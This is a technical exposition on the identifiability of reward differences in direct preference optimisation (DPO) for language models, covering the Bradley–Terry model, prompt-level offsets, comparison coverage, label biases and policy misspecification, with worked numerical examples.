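# Identifiability of reward differences in offline preference optimisation of language models

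## Preference pairs, implicit rewards and identifiability

Offline preference optimisation uses a fixed set of comparisons to adjust a language model so that people prefer its responses. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), the starting point for much later work.

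The theory behind DPO assumes that the judge's choices depend on a hidden reward, a number measuring how good each response is. The data record only the choices, and a choice between two responses gives information about the difference between their rewards, not about the level of either. Identifiability concerns what an unlimited number of such choices would determine about the reward and what they would leave undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues present the trained model as a reward model, so anyone who reads scores off it needs to know which differences between scores the data support.

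### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

"Offline" means that the dataset exists before training begins, and the model receives no feedback on new responses during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. The language model then generates new responses throughout training, and the reward model scores them.

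In the standard procedure, developers sample both responses from a single model, usually one they have already fine-tuned on example answers, and give them to human labellers. Real datasets don't always follow this procedure. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in two responses from an unknown large language model, so they trained a stand-in for that model on the preferred responses alone. For film reviews, they generated four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, formed all six possible pairs, and used a sentiment classifier instead of a human judge.

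Human labels are opinions. A labeller works under instructions and time pressure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Two reasonable labellers can disagree, so a usable model of the labels has to deal in probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response a function of the reward difference:

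P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of zero gives even odds, and a difference of ln 2 (about 0.69) gives the higher-reward response a two-in-three chance of being preferred. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) relates the formula to a model in which a judge perceives each reward with random error and picks the response that looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model.

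The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt therefore leaves every choice probability for that prompt unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero level of a reward model fitted to such data is arbitrary, separately for each prompt. A prompt-level offset is a quantity, like the 5 here, that depends only on the prompt and shifts the rewards of all its responses by the same amount.

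### From a penalised reward to the DPO loss

RLHF and DPO share a target. Both look for a policy, meaning a rule π(y|x) that gives each response y a probability under prompt x, and they want one that earns high reward without straying far from a reference model π_ref. The reference model is fixed, and normally it is the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The policy should maximise

average of r(x,y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

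where the average runs over responses drawn from π. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over those same responses of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves probability to responses that the reference model considers unlikely. The constant β sets the price of that movement. With a small β the policy concentrates on high-reward responses, and with a large one it stays close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation. They give two reasons for having the penalty at all: a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it came from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

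The best policy has an exact formula, which one can find by working on a single prompt. Write the objective as one average:

Σ_y π(y|x) · ( r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β. The reward can move inside the logarithm, which leaves the average of

log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) ) )

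This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over responses. Its sum is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a proper probability distribution, at the cost of a leftover term −log Z(x). That term contains no π, so it has no effect on which policy is best. What remains is a true KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore

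π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that rises with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

The formula is hard to use directly. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and Xiao and colleagues note that enumerating them all is impractical. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

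r(x,y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which anyone with both models can compute for any response. The second is the normalisation term, which is hard to compute and depends on the prompt but not on the response.

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model for two responses to the same prompt. The normalisation term appears once in r(x,y₁) and once, identically, in r(x,y₂), and the subtraction removes it:

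P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π_opt(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_opt(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

The cancellation is exact. No step approximates Z(x) or assumes that it is small. The last move replaces the unknown optimal policy with the model in training, π, and chooses its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Writing r̂(x,y) for the implicit reward of that model, and y_w and y_l for the winning and losing responses, the DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

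−log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) )

This is ordinary logistic regression on a difference of implicit rewards. Each preference pair requires four log-probabilities, two from each model, and training requires no separate reward model or fresh samples.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), a monograph on image generators that also rederives DPO, describes a policy's implied reward as identified only "up to the prompt-dependent constant" β log Z(x). The DPO loss does not depend on this term, which also made the optimal policy hard to compute.

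### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and let β = 1. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The true rewards are ln 2 for A and zero for B and C. Since exp(ln 2) = 2, the partition function is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.5. Dividing each of the three products by 1.5 gives the optimal policy.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward | True minus implicit |
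|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.288 | 0.405 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.200 | −0.405 | 0.405 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.133 | −0.405 | 0.405 |

The implicit reward of A is ln(0.667/0.5), or 0.288, and that of B is ln(0.2/0.3), or −0.405. Their difference is ln 2, or 0.693, which is correct. B and C also correctly have equal implicit rewards. But each implicit reward is below the true reward by the normalisation term, ln 1.5, or 0.405.

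The comparisons do not show that B and C are bad responses, even though their implicit rewards are below zero. B's probability fell from 0.3 to 0.2 because A's had to rise and the total had to stay at one. This constraint also sets the level of the implicit rewards, because the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r̂/β), must sum to one whatever the true rewards are. If all three true rewards were higher by 5, the partition function would grow from 1.5 to about 223, but the optimal policy and the implicit rewards would not change. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat rewards that differ only by a prompt-level offset as members of one equivalence class, since they all give the same optimal policy.

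### What it means for a reward difference to be identifiable

The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term "identifiability" in 1949. He asked what we still could not infer if we knew the full probability distribution of the observations, so that sample size was no longer a limit. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes identification, which concerns what can be learned from data, from statistical inference, which concerns how to learn it. A quantity that depends on the reward is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, any two rewards that imply the same distribution of data also agree on that quantity.

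The A–B difference in the example passes this test. With unlimited comparisons, A would win exactly two times in three, and under Bradley–Terry only a reward difference of ln 2 produces that frequency. The level of A's reward fails, because raising it from 0.693 to 5.693 leaves the label probabilities unchanged if the rewards of B and C rise by the same amount. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, prove the general version with tools from causal inference. The data determine the reward difference, which equals the inverse logistic function of the observed preference frequency, but they determine the reward levels only up to a constant that can depend on the prompt. The proof assumes that the recorded label is the one the labeller would give to that pair, that no hidden factor influences both which texts a labeller sees and which one the labeller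 prefers, and that every combination of a prompt and two responses has a positive probability.

Whether a reward is identifiable depends on both the data and the assumptions. Its absolute level can always be made unique by convention. For instance, some earlier work on reward models shifted the rewards to average zero. Such a convention selects one of the many rewards that fit, but adds no evidence that it is the true one.

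Estimation error, which arises because datasets are finite, can look like a failure of identification. With 100 comparisons of A and B, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about 0.21, nearly a third of the true value. With 10,000 it is about 0.02. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse this error separately from the question of what the data encode, and trace it to how lopsided the preferences are and how well the comparisons link the responses to one another. More data shrink this error but cannot recover the missing ln 1.5. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) draws the same contrast between statistical problems and identification problems in general.

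Optimisation can fail too. When DPO training starts, the model equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and so is the A–B difference. Lai and colleagues show that the slope of the logistic loss for a single label is the predicted probability that A wins, minus one if A won and minus zero if it lost. Averaged over many labels in the example, the slope is the predicted probability minus two thirds. Gradient descent therefore widens the difference until it reaches ln 2, where the slope is zero. A run that stops early might leave the difference at 0.3, even though the data determine the right answer and further training would reach it.

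### The assumptions behind the derivation

Each step above depends on a condition that real training may not meet. The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, the inverse logistic function still converts a preference frequency into a number, but that number is no longer the difference between two rewards. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the model requires preferences to depend only on reward differences and to be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should tend to prefer A to C), and neither requirement holds in practice.

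The sentiment classifier in the original DPO experiments always chose the continuation it scored as more positive, whereas a Bradley–Terry judge would sometimes choose the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a winning frequency of one corresponds to an infinite reward difference, so these labels identify which of two rewards is higher but not by how much. Human preferences raise a different problem, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate with medical experts who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. Comparisons from such users mix the effect of the text with the effect of who is judging it.

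The policy class must also be rich enough to match the reward differences. The proof of the optimal-policy formula lets π be any probability distribution, chosen separately for each prompt. A neural network shares a finite set of parameters across all prompts, so adjusting it for one prompt changes its behaviour on others, and it may be unable to match every reward difference at once. Rafailov and colleagues' result that implicit rewards can represent every class of rewards also requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero.

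Identifiability also depends on coverage, meaning whether the data compare the responses that matter. If the dataset in the example compares A with B and never includes C, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and it is lowest when that ratio is 10 to 3. The optimal policy has this ratio, with probabilities of 0.667 for A and 0.2 for B, but so does a policy that gives A 0.10, B 0.03 and C 0.87. Both policies achieve the same loss even on unlimited data, although the second usually produces C, which is worse than A and never appears in the dataset.

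A prompt-level offset, such as adding 5 to all rewards, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but an undetermined probability for C changes what the model does. Pukdee and colleagues show that, when Bradley–Terry holds, minimising the loss is guaranteed to recover the correct preference probabilities only for the pairs compared in the data. More data of the same kind do not help. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the same problem in a more general setting, where some outcomes are missing through an unknown process and a larger sample just contains more missing outcomes. The problem is hard to avoid for language, since any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that often at most one user has scored a given pair. Any judgement about unseen text therefore requires a further assumption,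 that the reward depends on a smaller set of features that responses share.

Finally, both responses must answer the same prompt. The normalisation term β log Z(x) cancels because it appears in both rewards. If the responses answer different prompts, x and x′, the difference β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′) remains in the comparison.

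## Proofs for ideal data: what same-prompt comparisons determine

Suppose that every preference pair does hold two responses to one prompt, that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that an unlimited supply of comparisons covers every pair of responses. For data this good, one can prove exactly which rewards remain possible. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards r and r′ equivalent when

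r′(x,y) − r(x,y) = f(x)

for some function f of the prompt alone, the prompt-level offset.

### One class, one policy, one implicit reward

Equivalent rewards, which differ only by an offset f(x) that depends on the prompt, produce the same preferences. For pairs, the offset cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues prove the same for rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, in which a judge ranks K responses by repeatedly picking a favourite from those that remain. The probability of each pick is exp(r) for the chosen response divided by the sum of exp(r) over the responses still available. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(f(x)), so the probability doesn't change. Ranking ten responses instead of two therefore provides more comparisons but no information about the offset.

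Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy. In the formula π_opt = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z(x), adding the offset f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

The converses of both statements also hold. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that complete comparisons determine the reward up to a prompt-level offset. Two rewards with the same optimal policy have identical implicit rewards, so they can differ only in their normalisation terms, which depend on the prompt alone. Complete comparisons and the optimal policy therefore give the same information about the reward, which is its equivalence class.

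Each class contains exactly one reward of the form β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any r in the class gives a reward in the same class, which equals β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) by the formula for the optimal policy. If a class contained two such rewards, from policies π and π′, they would differ by some f(x), so π′(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) = 0 and the two rewards are the same. The proof requires β above zero and a reference model that gives every response a positive probability.

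In the example with responses A, B and C, the reference model determines which member of the class DPO represents, here (0.288, −0.405, −0.405). With a reference model that gave each response a probability of one third, Z(x) would be 4/3 and the implicit rewards would be 0.405 for A and −0.288 for B and C. A's lead over B would still be 0.693. Two DPO models with different reference models can therefore assign different implicit rewards to the same response even when both give the correct reward differences.

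### Which uses tolerate an unknown offset

Whether the offset matters depends on how one uses the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test. In this test, a data source is a function f that maps a reward to a distribution of data, and an application is a function g that maps a reward to whatever one wants to compute. The data are sufficient for the application if f(r) = f(r′) always implies g(r) = g(r′).

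Complete same-prompt comparisons are enough for an application if adding a prompt-level offset to the rewards leaves its result unchanged. Computing the KL-penalised optimal policy and picking the best of several responses to a prompt both meet this condition. Comparing the average rewards of two policies over the same prompts does too, since the offset adds equally to both averages. The comparisons are not enough for keeping only the responses that score above a fixed threshold, because an offset of 5 on one prompt can lift all its responses above the threshold. They are also not enough for finding the prompts on which a model does worst, because an offset can change which prompts have the lowest rewards.

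An offset can cause problems in training even when it does not change the optimal solution. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this applies to the normalisation term in reinforcement learning, where leaving the term out of the reward can give gradient estimates with high variance and make training unstable. Earlier work subtracted the score of a human-written response to the same prompt, which amounts to estimating the normalisation term from one sample.

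Skalse and colleagues study agents that act over many steps in environments with finitely many states, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the labeller. They allow comparisons between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that begin in different starting states. If prompts are treated as starting states, this means comparing responses to different prompts. Such comparisons determine total rewards up to one constant shared by all starting states, whereas same-prompt comparisons leave a separate unknown constant for each prompt. Comparisons with an empty trajectory, whose reward is zero by definition, would determine the shared constant too.

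Their theorems also do not determine the reward of any step that cannot occur in the environment. This matters only when someone reuses the learned reward in an environment where the step can occur. If the two environments have very different reachable states, no guarantee holds, and the reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. Responses that a preference dataset never compares raise a similar problem, and a language model can produce them in ordinary use.

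### Responses outside the comparisons

When the data in the example never include C, the DPO loss fixes only the 10-to-3 ratio of A's probability to B's. Every policy with probabilities

A: 10s, B: 3s, C: 1 − 13s

fits equally well, for any s between 0 and 1/13. Setting s to 0.0667 gives the optimal policy, and setting it to 0.01 gives the policy that produces C 87% of the time. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, state the general rule. Multiplying the probabilities of both compared responses by the same number M leaves the difference of their implicit rewards unchanged, because log M appears in both. Here M is 0.15.

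With β = 1, the two policies are far apart on the objective from which DPO starts:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |
| s = 0.0667 (optimal) | 0.667 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.462 | 0.057 | 0.405 |
| s = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.069 | 1.049 | −0.980 |

The policy in the last row attains the minimum DPO loss but is much worse than the reference model. The KL penalty should rule it out, but DPO uses the penalty only to derive the formula for the optimal policy, and the resulting loss constrains only the ratios of compared responses. Jiang and colleagues make this criticism of both DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant that pushes the gap between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. They attribute the problem to a mismatch of support, since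 the penalty covers everything the model can produce while the loss covers only the responses compared in the dataset. They propose adding a term that keeps the probability of the reference model's training examples high.

Each policy with the 10-to-3 ratio is optimal for some reward of C. The policy with s = 0.0667 is optimal if C's reward equals B's, and the one with s = 0.01 is optimal if C's reward exceeds B's by 3.77. These rewards belong to different equivalence classes, and the data cannot determine which is correct without a comparison that involves C.

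The comparisons for a prompt determine all its reward differences when they connect all its responses in a graph. The graph has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that the data compare. If a path connects two responses, the difference between their rewards is the sum of the differences along the path. For example, if the dataset also compares B with C and finds even odds, then r(B) − r(C) = 0. Adding this to r(A) − r(B) = 0.693 gives r(A) − r(C) = 0.693 without a direct comparison of A and C. If no path connects two responses, the data do not determine their reward difference, because adding a constant to all the rewards in one connected group does not change the preference probabilities for the compared pairs. A prompt whose responses fall into k separate groups therefore has k free constants. Shifting all the groups by the same amount does not affect the policy,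 which leaves k − 1 constants that determine how the policy divides its probability among the groups.

Connecting n responses requires comparing at least n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, but published proofs often assume more. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a two-stage method. Developers first fit a separate reward model, then train the policy with a squared-error loss to match its implicit reward differences to the reward model's. Fisch and colleagues prove that the result is the KL-penalised optimal policy if every pair of responses can occur in training. By the path argument, a connected graph would be enough. Their method makes coverage easier, since a reward model can score pairs that no labeller has seen. But its scores for those pairs depend on how it generalises from the labelled ones, so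 the identification problem now lies in the reward model.

Estimating a reward difference through a path of comparisons also makes it less precise. With 100 comparisons on each link, the derived A–C difference has a standard error of about 0.29, compared with 0.21 for A–B.

For language, the comparison graph for each prompt is almost empty. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, and many datasets compare only two responses per prompt, so the graph has one line and every other response is an isolated point. If both responses always come from a reference model that gives every response a positive probability, unlimited sampling would eventually compare every pair, but no actual dataset comes close. In practice, the missing connections come from assumptions built into the network's shared parameters, not from the data.

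### Labels that always go one way

The path argument also assumes that each link gives a finite reward difference, which is not the case when the judge never errs. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with logistic noise determine the sizes of reward differences, while noiseless comparisons never determine the reward's scale and in some environments determine little beyond the order. They add that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

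The order of the rewards is enough to pick the best response, but the KL-penalised policy also depends on the size of the reward differences. It gives response A a probability of 0.667 if A's reward is higher by ln 2 and 0.952 if it is higher by ln 20.

When each pair in a dataset has only one label, the winner has won all of that pair's comparisons, even if a second labeller would have disagreed. Fisch and colleagues analyse a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, with a policy that has a separate parameter for each response. The loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where m is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The loss approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it, so the best fit makes every m infinite. A policy can approach this fit by moving the losers' probabilities towards zero while giving the winners any positive probability. Fisch and colleagues prove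 that these degenerate policies are exactly the minimisers of the loss. For example, if A beats B in the only comparison, a policy that produces A one time in a million and otherwise almost always produces a third response, C, fits as well as one that nearly always produces A, provided that B's probability approaches zero in both.

No value of β prevents this. Reaching m = 5, where the loss is only 0.007, requires A to be about 250 times as probable as B at β = 1, and nearly 10²² times as probable at β = 0.1. A larger β slows the drift because the gradient shrinks sooner, but the minimum is still at infinity.

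A connected comparison graph does not guarantee finite reward estimates. If the connected responses to a prompt can be split into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them, raising all of that group's rewards by the same amount always improves the fit. Finite estimates therefore require that, for every such split into two groups, some response in each group has beaten a response in the other.

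Fisch and colleagues use a toy policy to show where probability can move during training. The policy draws each word independently, so only word counts matter. For example, if the vocabulary is "clear", "vague", "short" and "answer", and "clear short answer" is preferred to "vague short answer", the shared words cancel, so each gradient step raises the score of "clear" and lowers that of "vague". At the start, every three-word sequence has a probability of 0.016. By the time the two scores reach +2 and −2, the probability of the preferred response has risen slightly and then fallen to 0.009, while that of "clear clear clear" has risen to 0.47. For policies of this kind, Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls as training proceeds, and that probability moves to sequences of the tokens that most distinguish the preferred response from the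 rejected one.

These theorems describe which outcomes are possible under the loss for very simple policies. Neural networks differ because they share parameters among responses, and developers stop training them after finitely many steps. Measurements are therefore needed to determine whether large models show likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the preferred responses themselves.

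Several methods, including IPO, force a finite answer, but the method then determines its size, not the labels. Suppose one response beats a second and the second beats a third. If IPO's target gap is 1 for each compared pair, the distance from best to worst is 2. Now suppose we add a comparison in which the best response beats the worst, in agreement with the other two. This pair also has a target gap of 1, so the least-squares fit shrinks the distance to 4/3. Fisch and colleagues object that evidence in favour of the best response has brought its score closer to the worst one's.

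Their own alternative adds the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which grows without limit as the policy's probability for any reference response approaches zero. In the same test, the extra comparison made almost no difference. This penalty also constrains the probability of C. Among policies with the correct 10-to-3 ratio, the one that minimises the penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.615, 0.185 and 0.2, so C keeps its reference probability. That is a cautious default, but the optimal value is 0.133, and the A–B comparisons give no information about it.

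### Which biases cancel

Labels reflect judges' habits as well as the quality of the text. Suppose that the reward behind the labels is

a(x) · r(x,y) + b(x) + c(x,y)

where r is the reward that developers want to recover and a(x) is positive. For two responses to one prompt, the difference is

a(x) · ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ) + c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)

| Term | Example | Effect on labels | Effect on the optimal policy |
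|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level offset b(x) | A judge marks down every answer to a hard question | None | None |
| Response-dependent bias c(x,y) | A judge likes long or confident answers | Adds to the reward difference | Favours responses with the trait |
| Prompt-dependent scale a(x) | Judges choose more randomly on some topics | Stretches or shrinks the difference | Acts like a β that varies by prompt |

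An order effect, such as favouring whichever response appears first on the screen, fits none of these terms because it depends on how the responses are presented, not on the text.

Same-prompt comparisons cannot separate the scale from the size of the difference. A difference of ln 2 at a scale of 1 and a difference of 2 ln 2 at a scale of ½ both make the better response win two times in three. Unlike the offset, the scale changes the policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. Doubling the rewards in the three-response example raises A's optimal probability from 0.667 to 0.8. The ranking of responses within a prompt holds under any positive scale, but claims that one prompt's responses differ more in quality than another's do not.

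A response-dependent bias does not cancel, and its effect can be large. If judges add 0.01 to the reward for each token, 50 extra tokens add 0.5. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one's by e⁵, or about 148. The comparisons determine only the sum of quality and bias, so any split between the two fits equally well. Comparing only responses of equal length would cancel a pure length bias, but it would also divide the graph into one group per length. The data would then not determine the constants between groups, which are required to choose between a long answer and a short one.

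Fisch and colleagues tested how much a link between length and preference harms training. They relabelled pairs of forum-post summaries using a reward model that served as the ground truth. The longer summary won in 61% of the pairs that differed clearly in length. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Every label agreed with the ground truth, so only the selection of pairs was skewed. In the sets where the longer summary won half the time or less, all the methods that distilled an explicit reward model beat DPO and IPO. The best method on those sets generally used an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. That result fits the algebra, since the ensemble added an assumption about length that could not be learned from the skewed pairs. On an unskewed dataset of helpfulness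 comparisons, the ensemble's advantage over DPO was small (49.7% wins against 46.9%).

Trying to remove a response-dependent bias can make the harmless offset matter again. Suppose that two responses to one prompt have 50 and 60 tokens and score 3.0 and 3.1, and two responses to another prompt have 200 and 210 tokens and score 1.0 and 1.1. Within each prompt, ten more tokens go with 0.1 more reward. A regression over all four responses gives a slope of about -0.13 per ten tokens, but adding an offset of 2 to the second prompt's scores brings the slope close to zero. Lamparth and colleagues show that subtracting such a pooled estimate makes the resulting policy depend on the arbitrary offset. They solve the problem by first subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and from its lengths, which gives a slope of 0.1 per ten tokens with or without the offset.

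Their main concern is that removing one bias can strengthen another, which they call reward bias substitution. They solve a simple case exactly, in which the reward is linear and the traits are normally distributed under the reference model. Let a be the reward's weight on length, and let ρ be the correlation between length and expressed confidence, with both traits scaled to unit variance. Deleting the length term changes the average confidence of the policy's answers by −ρa/β. If longer answers tend to sound less confident, ρ is negative and the policy's answers sound more confident on average after the deletion, even though the reward's weight on confidence has not changed.

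In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a length penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. The experiment used reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about DPO. The accompanying theorem, which is more general, shows that no score computed on a fixed distribution of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the evaluator knows the true reward, because the corrected policy may produce responses that are rare in that distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring several traits and the true reward on the trained policy's own responses can distinguish the two. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported the evidence needed to do this.

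### Shifts of token-level rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, and one can divide a response's reward among its tokens. This division introduces a further freedom, known as potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every partial text s, and to each token's reward it adds the number after the token minus the number before it. Skalse and colleagues set Φ to zero at terminal states, which here are finished responses. For a response of three tokens that passes through the partial texts s₁ and s₂, the total addition is

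( Φ(s₁) − Φ(x) ) + ( Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ) + ( 0 − Φ(s₂) ) = −Φ(x)

Each intermediate number appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes and only the prompt's number remains. When we treat the whole response as a single action, as Lamparth and colleagues do, potential shaping is therefore the same as a prompt-level offset. They use the term "gauge-invariant" for quantities that such an offset leaves unchanged, including the optimal policy.

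Rafailov and colleagues interpret the normalisation term, β log Z(x), as a soft value function of the reference model, and one can extend that function to partial texts. Let V(s) be β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s. V equals β log Z(x) for the bare prompt and the reward r(x,y) for a finished response. A token's share of the optimal policy's implicit reward is V after the token minus V before it, so the shares add up to r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

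Suppose that A and B both begin with "Yes" and C begins with "No". Then V is 0.405 at the prompt and 0.486 after "Yes". The word "Yes" receives 0.080 in both A and B, the rest of A receives 0.208, and the rest of B receives −0.486. The totals are 0.288 and −0.405, as before. Comparisons of whole responses determine the difference between these totals but not how the underlying reward divides among the tokens, since any choice of Φ gives another division that fits the comparisons.

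The cancellation depends on Φ having the same value at the end of every response. Adding 0.01 to the reward of every token does not telescope, so it raises the total reward by 0.01 times the number of tokens, which is the same length bias as before.

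## Proofs for weaker assumptions: link function, policy class and annotators

The proofs for ideal data assume a policy that can take any form, a logistic formula linking rewards to choices, and a single reward behind all the labels. None of these assumptions holds exactly when developers train a language model on human labels. This section drops them one at a time to show which conclusions depend on each, while still assuming unlimited comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

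### A policy class that cannot fit the reward

Each setting of a model's parameters produces one set of implicit rewards. With d parameters, the model can reach at most a d-dimensional surface in the space of all rewards, which has one dimension for every combination of prompt and response. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study this restriction when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They show that DPO selects the point on the surface that minimises

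Σ n(x,y,y′) · KL( p ‖ p̂ )

Here n(x,y,y′) is the number of times the dataset compares y with y′ under prompt x, p is the true probability that y wins, and p̂ is the model's prediction. If the surface contains the true reward up to a prompt-level offset, the minimum is zero whatever the counts are. Otherwise the model is misspecified and must get some pairs wrong, and the counts determine which ones.

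A small example shows what happens when prompts share parameters. One prompt asks for an explanation and another asks for a quick fact. Each has a long and a short response, the reference model gives every response a probability of ½, and β = 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, the log of the long response's probability divided by the short one's, which applies to both prompts. The long response's true reward is higher by 2 for the explanation and lower by 1 for the quick fact. The model's implicit reward difference is θ in both cases, so it cannot match both. If a share w of the pairs comes from the explanation prompt, the DPO loss is lowest when

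σ(θ) = w · σ(2) + (1 − w) · σ(−1)

| Share of pairs from the explanation prompt | How often the long response wins overall | θ from DPO | θ from RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.820 | 1.51 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.330 | −0.71 | 0.5 |

The last column assumes that RLHF has the true reward and that users send the two prompts equally often. RLHF's θ is then the average of 2 and −1. DPO averages winning probabilities instead of reward differences, so it gives a different θ even when the dataset has the same number of pairs for each prompt. When only 10% of the pairs concern explanations, DPO makes long responses less likely on both prompts. If short responses have a reward of zero, the average true reward then falls from 0.25 under the reference model to 0.165.

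The data still identify both reward differences, since the winning frequencies for each prompt give 2 and −1. The policy class causes the failure, which a second parameter would remove.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt in which DPO can make the best response less likely. Three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the reference model is uniform, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. If almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to fit them. With β = 10, θ settles near 0.1, and the probability of the best response falls from 0.333 to 0.301 while that of the second-best rises to 0.367. If most comparisons are between the first two responses, DPO lowers θ and the best response becomes more likely. Poor coverage by the reference model is not the cause, since it gives every response a probability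 of one third.

### Adding auxiliary variables to the reward

A limited policy class also makes some errors in the reward harmless. Gopalan and colleagues show that, for small changes to the policy, RLHF reaches the same parameters from two rewards exactly when their difference δ satisfies

average of δ(x,y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) = 0

The average is over prompts and over responses from the reference model, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A reward offset that depends only on the prompt always satisfies this equation, because the probabilities for a prompt must sum to one. A limited policy class also has other solutions, which are changes in reward that its parameters cannot capture.

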